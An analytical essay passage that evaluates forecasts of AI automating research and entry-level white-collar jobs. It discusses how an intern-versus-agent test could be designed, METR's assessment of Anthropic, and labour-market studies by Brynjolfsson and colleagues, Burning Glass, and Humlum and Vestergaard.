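A test of the intern claim could use their method but would also need human interns. Someone outside OpenAI would choose the tasks from projects that supervisors had planned for interns, before anyone knew which ones suited the agents. Many of the tasks should take several days. Interns and agents would work on the same tasks with the same amount of help, and graders would mark the results without knowing whether an intern or an agent had produced them. Unclear outcomes would still count in the total.

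The test would have to be fairly large. If interns succeeded at 60% of the tasks and agents at 50%, the testers would need nearly 400 tasks for each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At three days a task, the interns' side would take about 1,200 days of work, or 20 interns for a twelve-week summer. A university would struggle to pay for this, but a company that spends thousands of dollars a day on agents for some individual researchers could afford it.

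Access to evidence is the harder part. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's assessors had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers of such a report still can't check the result themselves, though having to trust METR instead of the company is an improvement.

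The companies don't use a common measure either. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It counted Claude as leading when Claude completed most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. A forecast that AI would do a quarter of a laboratory's research could come true at one company and fail at another just because they count differently.

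OpenAI's second target, an automated researcher due in March 2028, is also vague. Kahn says it would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, but "less" could mean almost any amount. OpenAI still has time to define the target by publishing the tasks, the pass mark and the name of an outside judge well before the deadline.

### Half of all entry-level white-collar jobs

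In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (VandeHei and Allen, 2025, *Behind the Curtain*).

The period runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so the forecast can't be proved wrong yet. It may never be possible to prove it wrong, because "could" gives no probability. The first part of the forecast also has no obvious measure, because official statistics count jobs by occupation and industry, and there is no agreed line between an entry-level job and the next one up. It is also unclear whether "half" means half of the jobs that existed in 2025 or half of those that would otherwise exist in 2030.

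The second half of the forecast is much easier to check, because governments publish unemployment rates every month. The US rate was 4.2% when Amodei spoke. With a labour force of about 170 million, a rate of 10% would mean roughly ten million more people out of work, and 20% would mean about 27 million more. Either would be a very large change within five years. The first half could easily come true without the second, because firms could halve their junior office jobs while most of the people who would have taken them found other work.

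### Young workers and missing jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing junior employment is a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do or was already used to do. Software development and customer service ranked near the top.

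The August 2025 version of the paper reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. Among software developers of that age, employment was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where they mostly used it to assist their own work.

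The 13% is a relative decline. If a firm went from 100 young accountants to 95 and from 100 young care workers to 109, the number of young accountants would have fallen by about 13% relative to the number of young care workers, even though the firm had only five fewer young accountants.

Comparing workers within the same firm rules out some other explanations, such as a bad year for the whole company, but not a change that affects only certain jobs. For example, technology companies hired many young programmers in 2021, when interest rates were low, and stopped when rates rose in 2022. The researchers found that the pattern remained when they left out technology firms, which weakens this explanation. But the decline began around the time ChatGPT came out, when few employers had had time to reorganise work around it.

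A November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs overall than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

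That pattern would hit young people hardest, since they are the ones looking for a first job. However, the size of the gap depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment was on trend in April 2023, more than half of the 1.5 million is growth that didn't happen, and assuming slower growth would make the gap smaller. GPT-4 was only a month old at that point, so AI can hardly have caused the first part of the fall, though it may have caused more of the later part.

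Even if AI accounted for all 1.5 million, that would be less than 1% of the American labour force. For unemployment to reach 10%, more than six times as many people would have to lose work or fail to find it. The report therefore gives some support to the direction of Amodei's forecast but very little to its size.

The strongest study on the other side is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, journalism and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Some employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots and others didn't, so the researchers could compare similar workers who differed mainly in how much they used AI. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation,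 and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time.

This is better evidence of cause than the American studies provide, because Humlum and Vestergaard knew who was using AI. But their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could finish tasks that take several hours, and an average over workers of all ages can hide a change among the youngest. If people aged 22 to 25 did 7% of the work in an occupation, a 13% fall in their hours would reduce total hours by about 0.9%. The study could have missed an effect that small, and Danish firms may respond differently from American ones, so the two studies can both be right.

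### Why hiring is a poor measure of ability

Suppose better data settled how many juniors employers were hiring. That still wouldn't settle whether AI could do the juniors' work, because each result has more than one explanation:

| | Employers hire fewer juniors | Employers hire as many as before |
|---|---|---|
| AI does junior work | It has replaced some of them | Demand has grown, or firms are training future seniors |
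| AI doesn't do junior work | Money is tight, firms hired too many before, or they are waiting to see what AI will do | Little has changed |

Forecasts may themselves reduce entry-level hiring, because some employers may wait for AI instead of training junior staff. A law firm that expects AI to draft its memos in two years may decide not to hire an associate who would need two years of training. If enough employers believe Amodei's forecast about jobs, it could partly come true before AI can do the work. A firm may also cut junior posts to pay for AI, and find out only afterwards whether the AI was worth it.

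AI may also eliminate junior jobs without doing all the work of a junior. A senior lawyer with a good drafting tool can write a memo without a junior's help, but still has to decide what the client needs and check the result. The junior's job disappears even though the senior lawyer, rather than the AI, does part of it.

Steady hiring is just as ambiguous as evidence of what AI can do. In the earlier legal memo example, AI drafts that were usable 95% of the time cut the human work per memo from four hours to 42 minutes. If lower prices led clients to order nearly six times as many memos, the firm would need as many hours of human work as before, even though AI was writing almost all the first drafts. A firm that will need partners in ten years also has to hire some associates now, whatever AI can do, unless it can later recruit partners trained by its rivals.

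Employers' records would be more informative than national totals. They could show who wrote the first draft of each piece of work, how much of that draft was kept, how long someone spent checking it, and whether the firm then left a junior post unfilled. OpenAI has begun to collect the first part of this information about its researchers. It could also record how many interns it takes each summer and what work it gives them.
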